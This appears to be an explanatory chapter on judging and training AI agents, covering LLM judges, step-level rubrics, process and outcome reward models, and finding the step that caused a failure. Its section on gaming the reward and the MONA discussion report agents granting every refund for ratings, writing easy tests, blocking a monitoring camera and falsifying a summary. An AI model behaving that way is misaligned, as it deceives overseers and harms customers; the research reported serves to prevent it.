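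Suppose a customer at the refund desk is owed 80 dollars. The agent pays the right amount, reverses the payment by mistake two steps later, and tells the customer that the money is on its way. A per-step judge would see a correct payment and pass that unit. A judge who read the payment log at the end of the case would see that the customer got nothing. Showing raters only the evidence for the unit still helps protect against the halo effect, but that evidence has to extend to the end of the case.

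This kind of leniency grows with the number of steps. The shop should suspect it if more units pass in long failed cases than in short failed ones. It can then give the same criteria to a judge that sees the whole case and compare the results on a sample that people have rated.

### Raters agree on the wrong answer

A list of criteria directs all raters to the same features, so they may agree more even if those features are the wrong ones. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three LLM judges scored texts that 32 models had written for 100 tasks. When each judge wrote its own scoring guide, the correlation between their scores was only about 0.24. Giving them the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) restored 62% of the total agreement, even though each judge still wrote its own standards under the headings.

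One of the texts was a pitch to investors for a Chinese tutoring company. The judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its format and confident projections. None of them accounted for China's 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring of this kind. Song and colleagues then had the judges write down background knowledge about the subject before scoring. Claude 4.5 Opus lowered its score from 9.3 to 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 9.9. The judges' scores agreed less after this step, but two of them were more accurate.

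Agreement also fell when Song and colleagues applied this method to whole collections of texts. For texts by DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between judges dropped from 0.64 to 0.43. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier agreement came from surface features such as fluency and format. The drop doesn't quite show this, because the judges also wrote their own scoring guides, which is enough to reduce agreement. The conclusion is better supported by the rise in agreement for educational and academic writing, where professional standards are well established. Different guides alone would not explain that rise.

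Making the criteria clearer does not necessarily bring the judges' ratings closer to people's. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five LLM judges from three companies. A model split existing scoring instructions into 75 sub-criteria, and the judges applied them to sample texts. The model then rewrote the sub-criteria on which the judges disagreed most. It had no access to human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote as many other sub-criteria, chosen at random.

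Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with *Krippendorff's alpha*, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. For news summaries, rewriting the disputed sub-criteria raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting the others had almost no effect. Disagreement was therefore a good guide to unclear wording. But agreement between the judges and human experts did not detectably change (difference in tau −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). For medical conversations and everyday chat, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standards Han and Kim set in advance.

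This is probably because disagreement shows where a criterion is ambiguous, but not which reading is right. Suppose the refund shop's policy unit reads "within 30 days", and some raters count from the order date while others count from delivery. An editor who has never seen the policy might choose the order date when the policy means delivery. The raters would then all agree, but they would be wrong about customers whose parcels arrived late. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and using a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

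Judges can also misread a clear criterion in the same way. One of the medical criteria passes a response only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Han and Kim wrote a response that was only a follow-up question, and two of the judges passed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the response should fail, then marked the criterion as met. A unit is therefore most safely worded so that "yes" plainly means the agent did well. For example, "The reply is free of false promises" is safer than "Does the reply contain false promises?"

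Huynh and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge agrees with people more when it scores separate criteria than when it gives one overall score. They used pupils' essays on three topics as well as the answers to instructions. The table shows the tau between GPT-4o's scores and people's. For the essays, it gives the range across four or five criteria.

| Material | Overall score | Criteria, one call each | Criteria, all in one call |
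|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, topic 1 | 0.437 | 0.362–0.497 | 0.388–0.464 |
| Essays, topic 4 | 0.695 | 0.627–0.673 | 0.595–0.696 |
| Essays, topic 6 | 0.629 | 0.524–0.610 | 0.510–0.652 |
| Answers to instructions | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.167 |

Separate criteria had no consistent advantage over an overall score. They did best on the first essay topic, which had the most complicated overall scoring guide. Four of the five criteria beat the overall score on that topic when the judge rated each in its own call, and all five did once Huynh and colleagues added context and examples. This fits the condition that splitting helps when the whole is hard to judge. On the answers to instructions, the overall score was better in every version.

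These comparisons are imperfect because each column measures agreement with a different set of human ratings. People may agree less about word choice than about essay quality, which would limit how well any judge could match them. The judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, date from 2024, and newer models may handle long lists of criteria better. However, Han and Kim used current models and found that merely presenting the original instructions as a list slightly lowered the judges' agreement for summaries and medical conversations. For summaries, the judges' match with experts also fell, from a tau of 0.501 to 0.480, though this drop could be due to chance.

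Human ratings can be wrong too, so none of this work measures accuracy directly. The refund shop can measure it by comparing its raters' answers with a senior specialist's. If new instructions make the raters agree more with one another but no more with the specialist, the shop has improved only their consistency.

### Too many pieces

GPT-4o agreed with people far less on the instructions when it answered all the yes-or-no questions in one call (tau of 0.167) than when each question had its own call (0.464). Llama's results were almost the same, at 0.166 and 0.445. Huynh and colleagues found that the judges leaned heavily toward "yes" when they answered everything together. A shop that used such a judge would see a high pass rate and might credit its agent for it.

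People also judge less well when they have to watch for too much at once. Tavares, Sadowski and Eva tested this in *Asking for Less and Getting More* with 87 people who train paramedics. Everyone watched the same four nine-minute videos of paramedics treating a patient whose heart was failing. One group rated six aspects of each performance, such as communication, decision making and procedural skill. Members of the other groups rated only two aspects each, and the researchers randomly combined ratings from three of these people to cover all six.

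| | One rater, six aspects | Three raters, two aspects each |
|---|---|---|
| Separate points of feedback | 27.7 | 42.9 |
| Left out an aspect on at least one video | 70% | 24% |
| Agreement between raters (reliability) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Overall reliability | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The average scores were almost identical in both conditions, so a manager who looked only at the averages would not have noticed the overload. The raters with six aspects noticed or mentioned less, but they were no more likely to say something false.

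The reliability figures overstate the benefit of a narrower focus, because the combined ratings come from three people. Averaging three independent raters can raise a reliability of 0.58 to as much as 3 × 0.58 / (1 + 2 × 0.58), or 0.81, even if no rater is any better. The feedback is stronger evidence that a narrower focus helps. Raters with six aspects made about 4 to 5 points per aspect on each video, while raters with two aspects made about 6 to 9. Not all the differences were statistically significant, but all were in the same direction.

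The three raters in the study by Tavares and colleagues still covered all six aspects between them, so the study does not show that a shop should check fewer things. Using separate raters, which reduces the halo effect, should therefore help with overload too. If the refund shop can't afford several raters for the same case, one specialist could go through it several times. Tavares and colleagues consider this possible but did not test it. Signs of overload include blank ratings, shorter comments and long runs of identical answers. The shop can also change the order of the units. If raters pass a unit more often when it comes last, they are probably tired.

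Reducing the raters' workload does not help if splitting the judgment has removed the connections between its parts. On GPQA Diamond, where splitting reduced the number of correct answers from six to one, Xu and colleagues found that most questions required several pieces of expert knowledge at once. For example, working out a molecule's structure may mean finding the one candidate that fits both its measured spectrum and its symmetry. On some questions the model was at least 90% confident in every subtask, sent none of them to people, and still got the final answer wrong. The one question still answered correctly after splitting was about a chemical synthesis whose steps follow in order.

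The number of subtasks does not explain these results. Questions from GPQA Diamond had an average of 7.1 subtasks and those from Humanity's Last Exam had 10.1, yet splitting helped on Humanity's Last Exam. The two questions answered correctly with splitting on that exam were narrow, about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the permeability of textiles, and people could break them into separate searches.

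Splitting up a refund case can also hide an error. Suppose a customer buys two items under an offer that takes 30 dollars off the pair, then returns both, and the agent refunds each at its list price. A rater who checks each refund against the price list will mark both correct, even though together they exceed what the customer paid by 30 dollars. To catch the error, the shop also needs a rater to see the whole order and compare the total refund with the total payment.

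## Step ratings as a training signal

The refund shop can use its ratings to train the agent as well as to judge it, but wrong ratings then do more harm. A wrong rating used as a reward can teach the agent to repeat a mistake in thousands of cases, whereas one in a monthly report misleads its readers.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent attempts a task, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with high rewards. The reward can be based on the result alone (outcome supervision) or on the steps as well (process supervision).

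### One score for many steps

If the agent gets a reward of zero for the headphones case, training discourages everything it did there, including finding the right order. Working out which steps deserve the credit or blame for a result is the *credit assignment* problem. Training on other cases partly solves it, because the agent also finds the right order in cases that go well, but this takes many cases.

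GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular training method, has a model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, point out that every word of an attempt then gets the same credit, whether it helped or not. The method also learns nothing from the rewards when all the attempts get the same one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this happens in a group of G attempts with probability

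p^G + (1 − p)^G

If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight attempts give no training signal, nearly always because all eight fail. On one set of hard math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model failed every sampled attempt on 79.2% of the problems before training and on 77.5% after one training pass through the set.

### How a process reward model works

A *process reward model* scores the steps of an attempt. To train one, developers collect attempts and label each step, usually as correct or incorrect. The model predicts each step's label from the task and the attempt up to the end of that step, and learns from the difference between its prediction and the label. An *outcome reward model* learns from one label per attempt, which marks the final answer as right or wrong.

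Developers can use either model to choose the best of several attempts, or to supply rewards while training the agent. To choose among attempts, they have to combine the step scores into one number, often by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If the model gives the five units of the headphones case 0.95, 0.95, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.90, the product is 0.15. A draft that correctly refuses the refund and gets 0.95 on every unit scores 0.77, so the shop would use that draft.

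### The founding experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school problems. One model learned from rewards for correct final answers, and another learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Each then produced 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The reward models were trained either on whether final answers were correct or on 9,856 step labels from people who marked the first major mistake in each solution.

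| Trained on | Chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer rewards | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer rewards | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to wrong answers about equally often, but the model trained on final answers more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one solution, it wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the correct total of 12.

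Most of this improvement came from the human-written solutions rather than the step ratings. When both reward models chose among solutions from the same model, human step labels only reduced the share of flawed solutions from 4.4% to 3.5%, and the raters disagreed too often for that difference to be strong evidence. After further training against the reward models, the outcome version did slightly better, with 3.4% of solutions flawed, compared with 3.8% for the step version.

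The outcome reward model seems to have learned to check steps, although it was trained on outcome labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking the steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. They also warn that mathematics may be a special case, because a wrong step there rarely leads to a right answer, while manipulating a customer may well lead to a high satisfaction rating.

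*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model, harder problems and far more feedback. People labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. For labeling, the researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that the current process reward model had rated highly, because each contained at least one mistake the model had missed. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

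The resulting model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 attempts per question, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small models of both kinds on the same solutions, with the large process reward model supplying the labels. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Both kinds of feedback give the same information about a correct solution, but step labels also show where the first mistake is in a wrong one.

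Lightman and colleagues tested only how well reward models choose among finished solutions, and did not use the step scores to train the model that wrote them. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) nevertheless described the results as encouraging for safety. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, but here the method that rewards reasoning people endorse also performed better. OpenAI said it did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

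### Step judging without step labels

Human step labels have since become less central. Researchers turned to labels from continuations or from stronger models, and models such as DeepSeek-R1 showed how much reinforcement learning can achieve with answers that a program can check. General-purpose models also became good at judging steps. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution, a model trained on Lightman's human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, while GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 with only a prompt. GPT-5.4-Instruct is far more capable overall, so the difference is weak evidence about the value of the labels.

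These scores come from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the 2022 finding about outcome reward models. Fan, Cong and colleagues had a small judge reason about a solution, label each step and then give a verdict on the result, and they rewarded only the verdict. Training on 3,200 attempts raised the judge's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, although the judge got no feedback on whether its step labels were right.

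The same method helped much less with agents. On AgentProcessBench, the judge's first-error accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The two tests use different measures, but Fan and colleagues have an explanation for the smaller gain. They prove a lower limit on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps, which in words is

uncertainty about the result before reasoning − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the result that remains even with correct step labels

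The last term is small in mathematics, because the result nearly always follows from the steps, but it is larger for agents. For example, a refund agent may take only sensible steps and still fail because it never opened the refund policy. A judge can therefore learn to predict failure without learning to mark any particular step as wrong.

Some judges also learned shortcuts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, kept improving at verdicts while its step labels got worse. Better step labels don't guarantee that a judge will choose better answers. The judge that improved by 25 points on ProcessBench chose a right answer from eight attempts 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% afterwards.

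### Whether outcomes need more data

If outcome feedback can teach a judge to check steps, perhaps the advantage of step labels was never fundamental. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a version of this claim. Suppose a developer has records of many attempts, each with only a total score, and assumes that the total is the sum of hidden rewards for the steps. The developer fits a model of step rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible, then trains an agent on the fitted rewards as if people had supplied them. Apart from a constant factor, the error in estimating how well a new agent would do is at most

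H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps per attempt, n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of reward models the developer considers, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new agent takes an action in a given situation and how often the recorded agent took it.

C concerns single actions, which is surprising because earlier reasoning had suggested that outcome feedback requires coverage of whole sequences. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two options, the situations don't depend on earlier choices, and the recorded agent chose at random. Each sequence then has a probability of about one in a million, so the records probably don't contain the best one. But each option appears about half the time at each step, so C is only 2.

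The guarantee holds only if the true reward is among the models the developer considers, the records cover the actions the new agent will take, and the total scores measure what the developer wants. The headphones customer's five-star rating doesn't measure what the developer wants.

Even then, "no harder" holds only up to factors that depend on the length of the task. With C unchanged, going from 5 steps to 20 multiplies the number of attempts the guarantee requires by 64, although fewer may be enough in practice. Coverage is also harder to achieve for language agents, because their situation usually includes the whole record of the attempt so far. If every earlier detail matters, two attempts that differ at the first step never reach the same situation again, and covering single actions becomes as hard as covering whole sequences. This also hurts learning from step rewards, so the two methods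 remain comparable, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful for either.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the fitted step rewards identify the faulty step, because they only have to add up to the right totals. If the agent always pays after approving a refund, blaming the approval fits the records as well as blaming the payment. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the training algorithms, but developers still have to use the algorithms that exist.

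### Results for agents and small models

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* that process reward models built for mathematics do badly with agents that analyze data. An agent may guess a column name, get an error message and learn the right name from it. The models rate this useful attempt as a serious mistake. They also miss silent errors, such as when an agent says it has drawn a danger zone on a map and saved the image, but the zone isn't there.

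Qiu and colleagues built DataPRM, a judge that runs its own code to check what happened. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to an error the agent can learn from, and 0 to a mistake the agent can't recover from. The table shows how often each method's chosen attempt was right on DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks.

| Chosen by | From 4 attempts | From 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 38.0% |
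| The agent's own model as judge | 35.6% | 39.8% |
| Mathematical model, 7 billion parameters | 29.6% | 24.0% |
| Mathematical model, 72 billion parameters | 30.2% | 29.1% |
| DataPRM, 4 billion parameters | 37.1% | 40.9% |

DataPRM's lead over a majority vote is about 13 tasks in 450, which is modest for a specialized judge. The mathematical models got worse when they had more attempts to choose from, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong attempt that they rate highly. Qiu and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward that was half outcome and half average step score, and it beat an agent trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only agent's rewards stopped rising after about 200 training steps as its answers lost variety.

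The quality of step labels also depends on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models that answer questions by searching, compares its labels with those of a leading model. Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches. It was only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added useful information, so rewards for those steps would be close to random.

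Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared step rewards with final-answer rewards for training a very small model, with half a billion parameters. A step earned a reward if its calculation matched one in the reference solution. On grade-school math problems, the model got 63.7% right when trained on step rewards alone and 53.8% when trained on final-answer rewards alone. A mixture with 90% of the weight on steps reached 61.1%, but one with 10% on steps reached 49.3%, which was worse than using no step reward. The reference calculations usually include the one that produces the answer, so the step reward covered most of what the final-answer reward did and also credited the intermediate calculations.

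The detailed results contradict the abstract's claim that step rewards improve reasoning. On 45 problems, the reasoning was valid in 22% of solutions after training on steps alone, compared with 40% after training on final answers and 60% with the 90% mixture. The model trained on steps alone also wrote much longer solutions, with repeated steps and contradictions. It had learned to produce many calculations that matched the reference, despite a penalty for excessive length.

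### When step rewards change the best action

Step rewards can reward a worse action more than a better one, even if every individual rating seems reasonable. Suppose a customer says that the headphones arrived two weeks ago, and the agent can either decide at once or check the delivery record first. If deciding at once is right 70% of the time and checking first is right 95% of the time, an outcome reward favors checking.

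Suppose a rater scores visible progress, giving 1.0 for a decision and 0.2 for a look-up. If each action gets only its own score, deciding at once scores higher than looking something up first, 1.0 to 0.2. If the look-up also gets full credit for the decision that follows, it scores higher, 1.2 to 1.0. If it gets only a fraction γ of that credit, its score is 0.2 + γ, which is higher than 1.0 only when γ is above 0.8.

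The general condition, given by Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, is that at every point in a task, any action that maximizes the total step reward must also maximize the expected outcome. The two rewards can have completely different sizes as long as this condition holds. Full credit alone doesn't ensure that it does. In the example, every further look-up adds another 0.2, so the agent can raise its total reward by opening the same record repeatedly while the customer waits.

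A known remedy, *potential-based shaping*, keeps the outcome reward and adds a reward at each step equal to the change in an estimate of how promising the situation is. If the look-up raises the estimate from 0.70 to 0.95, it receives 0.25. The final decision receives the outcome reward minus the latest estimate, which averages zero here. The average total is therefore 0.25 with the look-up and zero without it, which matches the difference in the chance of a right decision. A second look-up that reveals nothing leaves the estimate unchanged, so it receives no reward.

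The estimate doesn't have to be accurate. If it wrongly fell to 0.50 after the look-up, the look-up would lose 0.20, but the decision would then gain 0.45 on average, so the total would still be 0.25. But the remedy requires a trustworthy outcome reward, and later steps must count fully. In a related result, Jia and colleagues prove that developers can safely use value gain as a step reward, whereas rewarding the level of expected success after each action can favor the wrong behavior.

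Wu and colleagues tested the condition in a guessing game where agents pay for clues and the best strategy can be calculated exactly. Agents trained on outcomes came close to that strategy. Agents trained on immediate progress behaved more like a player who considers only the next clue. The researchers then raised γ, which gives actions more credit for later progress. Behavior shifted toward the best strategy when γ was between 0.5 and 0.7, and the step reward stopped favoring wrong actions between 0.90 and 0.95. A language model that played the game in ordinary words showed the same contrast between outcome and immediate rewards. The game is small and the researchers wrote its step rewards by hand, so these thresholds won't apply to a refund desk.

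### Gaming the reward

Agents can exploit both kinds of reward. If the refund agent's reward is the customer's star rating, it can increase that reward by granting every refund. Uesato and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an assistant trained on overall satisfaction steers its users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. This raises its score without leaving any sign of a problem in the recorded results.

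An agent trained on step rewards can learn to write steps that only look good to the judge. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a model directly on combined step scores, the scores rose but the share of answers verified as correct stayed flat. A process reward model is learned too, and it misjudges some steps. Training against it rewards the agent for producing steps that the reward model overrates.

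Their own method, VeriGate, limits the damage by using step scores only when every attempt in a group fails. Otherwise, the checked result alone determines the reward. Average accuracy on six sets of problems rose by about 20% for a small model and 12% for a larger one. A step's credit includes the scores of all later steps, measured against the group's average. Agrawal and colleagues prove that an agent gains nothing from a trick that raises all these totals equally. But the proof doesn't cover padding an attempt with extra steps. If the scores are positive, those steps add credit, which can favor long attempts over short ones.

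Some steps don't need a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking steps with programs derived from the inputs and outputs that each operation allows. The refund shop could have a program compare the payment with the decision, which leaves the agent little to exploit as long as the log is accurate. But the shop can't easily write a program that detects a misleading reply.

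### The case for supervising process

The research organization Ought argued in 2022 that developers should supervise an AI system's process rather than its outcomes wherever they can. Outcomes are often unavailable. Developers can't wait thirty years to check a policy forecast before training the next model, for example. People already trust much complicated work before seeing its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a plan whose parts they understood. Ought wanted AI systems to divide long tasks into short ones that people can judge in the same way. It also argued that supervising process is safer, because a system can't game an outcome measure that plays no role in its training.

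Much of what is now called process supervision doesn't meet this standard. A label based on how often continuations from a step succeed comes from outcomes, so a step that leads to a five-star rating by deceiving the customer gets a good label. Only a rater who judges the step on its merits would mark it down.

Ought itself raised the most serious objection. A developer can almost always improve any measure by training all the parts of a system together for the final result, but people can then no longer check what the parts mean. Companies that compete on results will feel pressure to train this way, and Ought conceded that image recognition and language processing had already adopted the practice. It hoped that good process-based systems would reduce the pressure and might reject changes that made them harder to understand.

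Later developments mostly support the objection for tasks where a program can check the answer. Reasoning models trained on final answers succeeded, so developers had little reason to pay for human step labels. The objection is weaker for work whose results arrive late or are easy to fake, because the developer has no good final measure to train on.

### Rewarding foresight without rewarding schemes

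*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", aims to keep the safety benefit of process supervision without making the agent short-sighted. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn to set up a later reward by illegitimate means. For example, the refund agent might falsely write "arrived 14 days ago" in its summary of the request because that date makes the later policy check pass and pleases the customer.

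MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how much it will help the rest of the task. Later events don't change that reward. A false summary therefore earns nothing from the refund it makes possible, and the overseer has no reason to approve it. In the earlier example, deciding at once earned 1.0 and the look-up 0.2. If the overseer adds 0.9 to the look-up because it is likely to prevent a mistake, the total is 1.1 and the agent learns to look first, even though it gets no credit for the decision that follows.

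In one of the *MONA* experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and earned a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, while MONA avoided this. In another experiment, an agent in a simple simulated world was supposed to push one box into a hole. Under ordinary training, it learned to block the camera monitoring it so that it could push in more boxes. MONA prevented this too. Both tasks are much simpler than real office work.

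With this method, the agent plans only as well as the overseer can judge a step in advance, so it won't discover a good strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. It can also game a single step, for example by writing a summary that sounds more careful than it is. *MONA* accepts both limits because a trick confined to one step is easier to catch than a scheme spread over many. A refund specialist can compare one summary with one customer message, but needs to do so before the agent's later steps make the summary look right.

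## Finding the step that caused the failure

To fix an agent by training it or rewriting its instructions, a developer has to know which step made it fail. In the headphones case, the unit ratings show this because only the policy decision failed. But a run of 60 steps can contain several mistakes, and not all of them contribute to the failure.

### Wrong steps, visible failures and decisive errors

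*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that had to count the films two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that listed *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the team answered five, but the correct answer was six.

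The failure became visible at step 19, but it came from the mistake at step 16. A *decisive error* is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed attempt into a success. Let Y(t) be 1 if the attempt succeeds once somebody corrects step t and the agents carry on from there, and 0 if it still fails. The decisive error is then the step

t* = min { t : step t is wrong and Y(t) = 1 }

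Steps 16 and 19 are both wrong, and correcting either would have produced the right answer. Even at step 19, replacing "five" with "six" would have been enough. Step 16 is decisive because it is the earlier of the two. Step 12 came before both, but it was not wrong. A step can also be wrong without being decisive. For example, a misread date is not decisive if the refund agent corrects it before making its decision.

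*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the failure step differently, as the earliest point after which every possible continuation fails. In the invented counts for the headphones case, one continuation in ten recovered from the wrong policy decision, so failure became inevitable only with the payment. This definition therefore selects the payment, while Deng and colleagues' selects the policy decision. A developer needs to know about the policy decision to prevent the mistake, and about the payment to add a final check before it.

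### Two errors, each enough to fail the task

Suppose that the agent in the headphones case also promises the customer a voucher that the shop doesn't offer. Correcting only the policy decision leaves the false promise in place, and correcting only the reply doesn't recover the 80 dollars. Since neither correction alone would make the case a success, the case has no decisive error under the definition, even though the agent made two obvious errors.

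One alternative is to look for a *minimal set of repairs*, meaning corrections that together make the attempt succeed and are all necessary. Here, those are corrections to the policy decision and the reply.

Another method is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory and divides a result among its contributors. It starts from a case without errors, adds the errors one at a time in every possible order, and averages each error's contribution across those orders. If the policy error is added first, it turns a success into a failure and contributes 1, and the false promise then contributes 0. In the opposite order, the false promise contributes 1 and the policy error contributes 0. Each error therefore gets (1 + 0) / 2, or one half.

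*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies Shapley values to failures that need both errors. For example, the agent might wrongly approve a refund, and a later check might fail to stop the payment. Whichever error is added second contributes 1, so averaged over both orders, each again gets one half.

| | Each error is enough | Both errors are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Wrong refund and false promise | Wrong approval and missed check |
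| After correcting one error | The case still fails | The case succeeds |
| Minimal set of repairs | Both errors | Either error |
| Decisive error | None | The earlier error |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Shapley values are thus a fair way to share blame, but they don't show how many repairs a developer has to make. They also take a lot of computation. Five units have 32 possible combinations of errors, and 40 steps have more than a trillion, so Shah estimates the values from a random sample of orders. In a test on a small artificial model rather than a real agent, the failure happened only if two particular steps out of three both went wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for the third, close to the equal split predicted by theory. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also uses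 Shapley values to divide responsibility.

### Omissions, missed recoveries and faulty tools

In many failed runs, the agent took no wrong step but stopped too soon. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, searched 596 failed customer-service runs for an action that had made the correct result impossible. Only 66 runs (11%) contained one. In the others, the agent could still have finished the job when it stopped. The share of runs with such an action was about 2% for the simulated shop and nearly 40% for the airline.

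For those runs, Naagarajan and Streif adopted the convention of labeling the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step. Such labels cluster at the end of a run, so a rule that always picks the last step, without reading the run, matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. When they kept only the failures whose decisive step they could confirm, the rule did little better than chance. A published accuracy therefore means little unless this rule's score is reported beside it. The refund shop can rely on its units to catch omissions. If the agent never replies to the customer, the unit for telling the customer fails, even though no single step caused the failure.

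Sometimes a later step should have caught the mistake. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that invents a fact and a second agent, two steps later, that is supposed to check facts but misses it. They blame the checker, because the attempt could still have succeeded until then. Under the definition of a decisive error, the invented fact is to blame if correcting it would have saved the attempt. The more useful label depends on whether the developer can more easily prevent the mistake or catch it. Like value gain, the decisive error depends on the agent, because a better agent might have recovered from the mistake.

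The fault can also lie outside the agent. Suppose the shop's policy document wrongly allows refunds for 60 days. The agent reads and applies it correctly, and gives away the 80 dollars. No step is wrong given its input, so a search for a wrong step will either find nothing or flag a correct step. The definition covers this case only if it also allows corrections to tool results and instructions, as Shah's method does.

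To find the step that caused a failure, a judge needs to see what the agent was given as well as what it produced. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures in an earlier benchmark could not be reliably explained from the agents' outputs alone. On their own data, adding the inputs and a description of the system raised a judge's accuracy at identifying the exact step from 17% to 30%, and at identifying the responsible agent from 54% to 66%.

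### How often judges find the step

That earlier benchmark, *Who&When* (2025), contains 184 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents. Experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Naagarajan and Streif report that the first methods found the step in 25.5% of cases on one part of the data and 8.8% on the other. Newer models do better with only a prompt. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic found 43% to 52% of the steps in short runs and 25% to 39% in long ones. Judging by the percentages, the test sets had only 63 and 28 runs, so the differences between models mean little.

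The original error is hard to find partly because mistakes spread. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that later steps can look worse than the original error because they inherit it. *BLADE* (2026) therefore separates new errors from inherited ones and from repairs. Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, maps which steps use information from earlier steps, marks suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and then has a language model choose the decisive error. In the film example, the map links step 12 to step 16 and step 16 to step 19, which leads the judge to compare the table with what the second agent made of it.

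The table shows accuracy in percent when every method used the same model, GLM-5.2. The right-hand columns come from 300 text-only runs in *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark with 12,326 failures.

| Method | *Who&When*, exact step | *Who&When*, agent | *Pro*, exact step | *Pro*, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole run | 17.9 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| Best of six other methods | 43.5 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 77.5 |
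| DeFA | 52.7 | 72.3 | 80.3 | 85.4 |

Much of DeFA's lead comes from the links between steps. When Deng and colleagues hid these links from the final judge but showed it the same candidate steps, accuracy on *Who&When* fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Long runs remain hard even for DeFA, which found only 17.2% of the failure-causing steps in runs of 33 to 130 steps.

The single prompt did almost four times as well on *Who&When Pro* as on *Who&When*, so the newer data must be easier. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects one error. This gives a clear label, but it probably also makes the error easier to find, because the steps before it came from a run that succeeded and contain few other mistakes to confuse the judge. An injected error may also stand out from the agent's usual work, whereas an agent's own mistake is usually consistent with the model's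 reasoning. The runs in the subset also seem to be shorter. For a shop judging its agent's natural failures, 52.7% is the more realistic guide.

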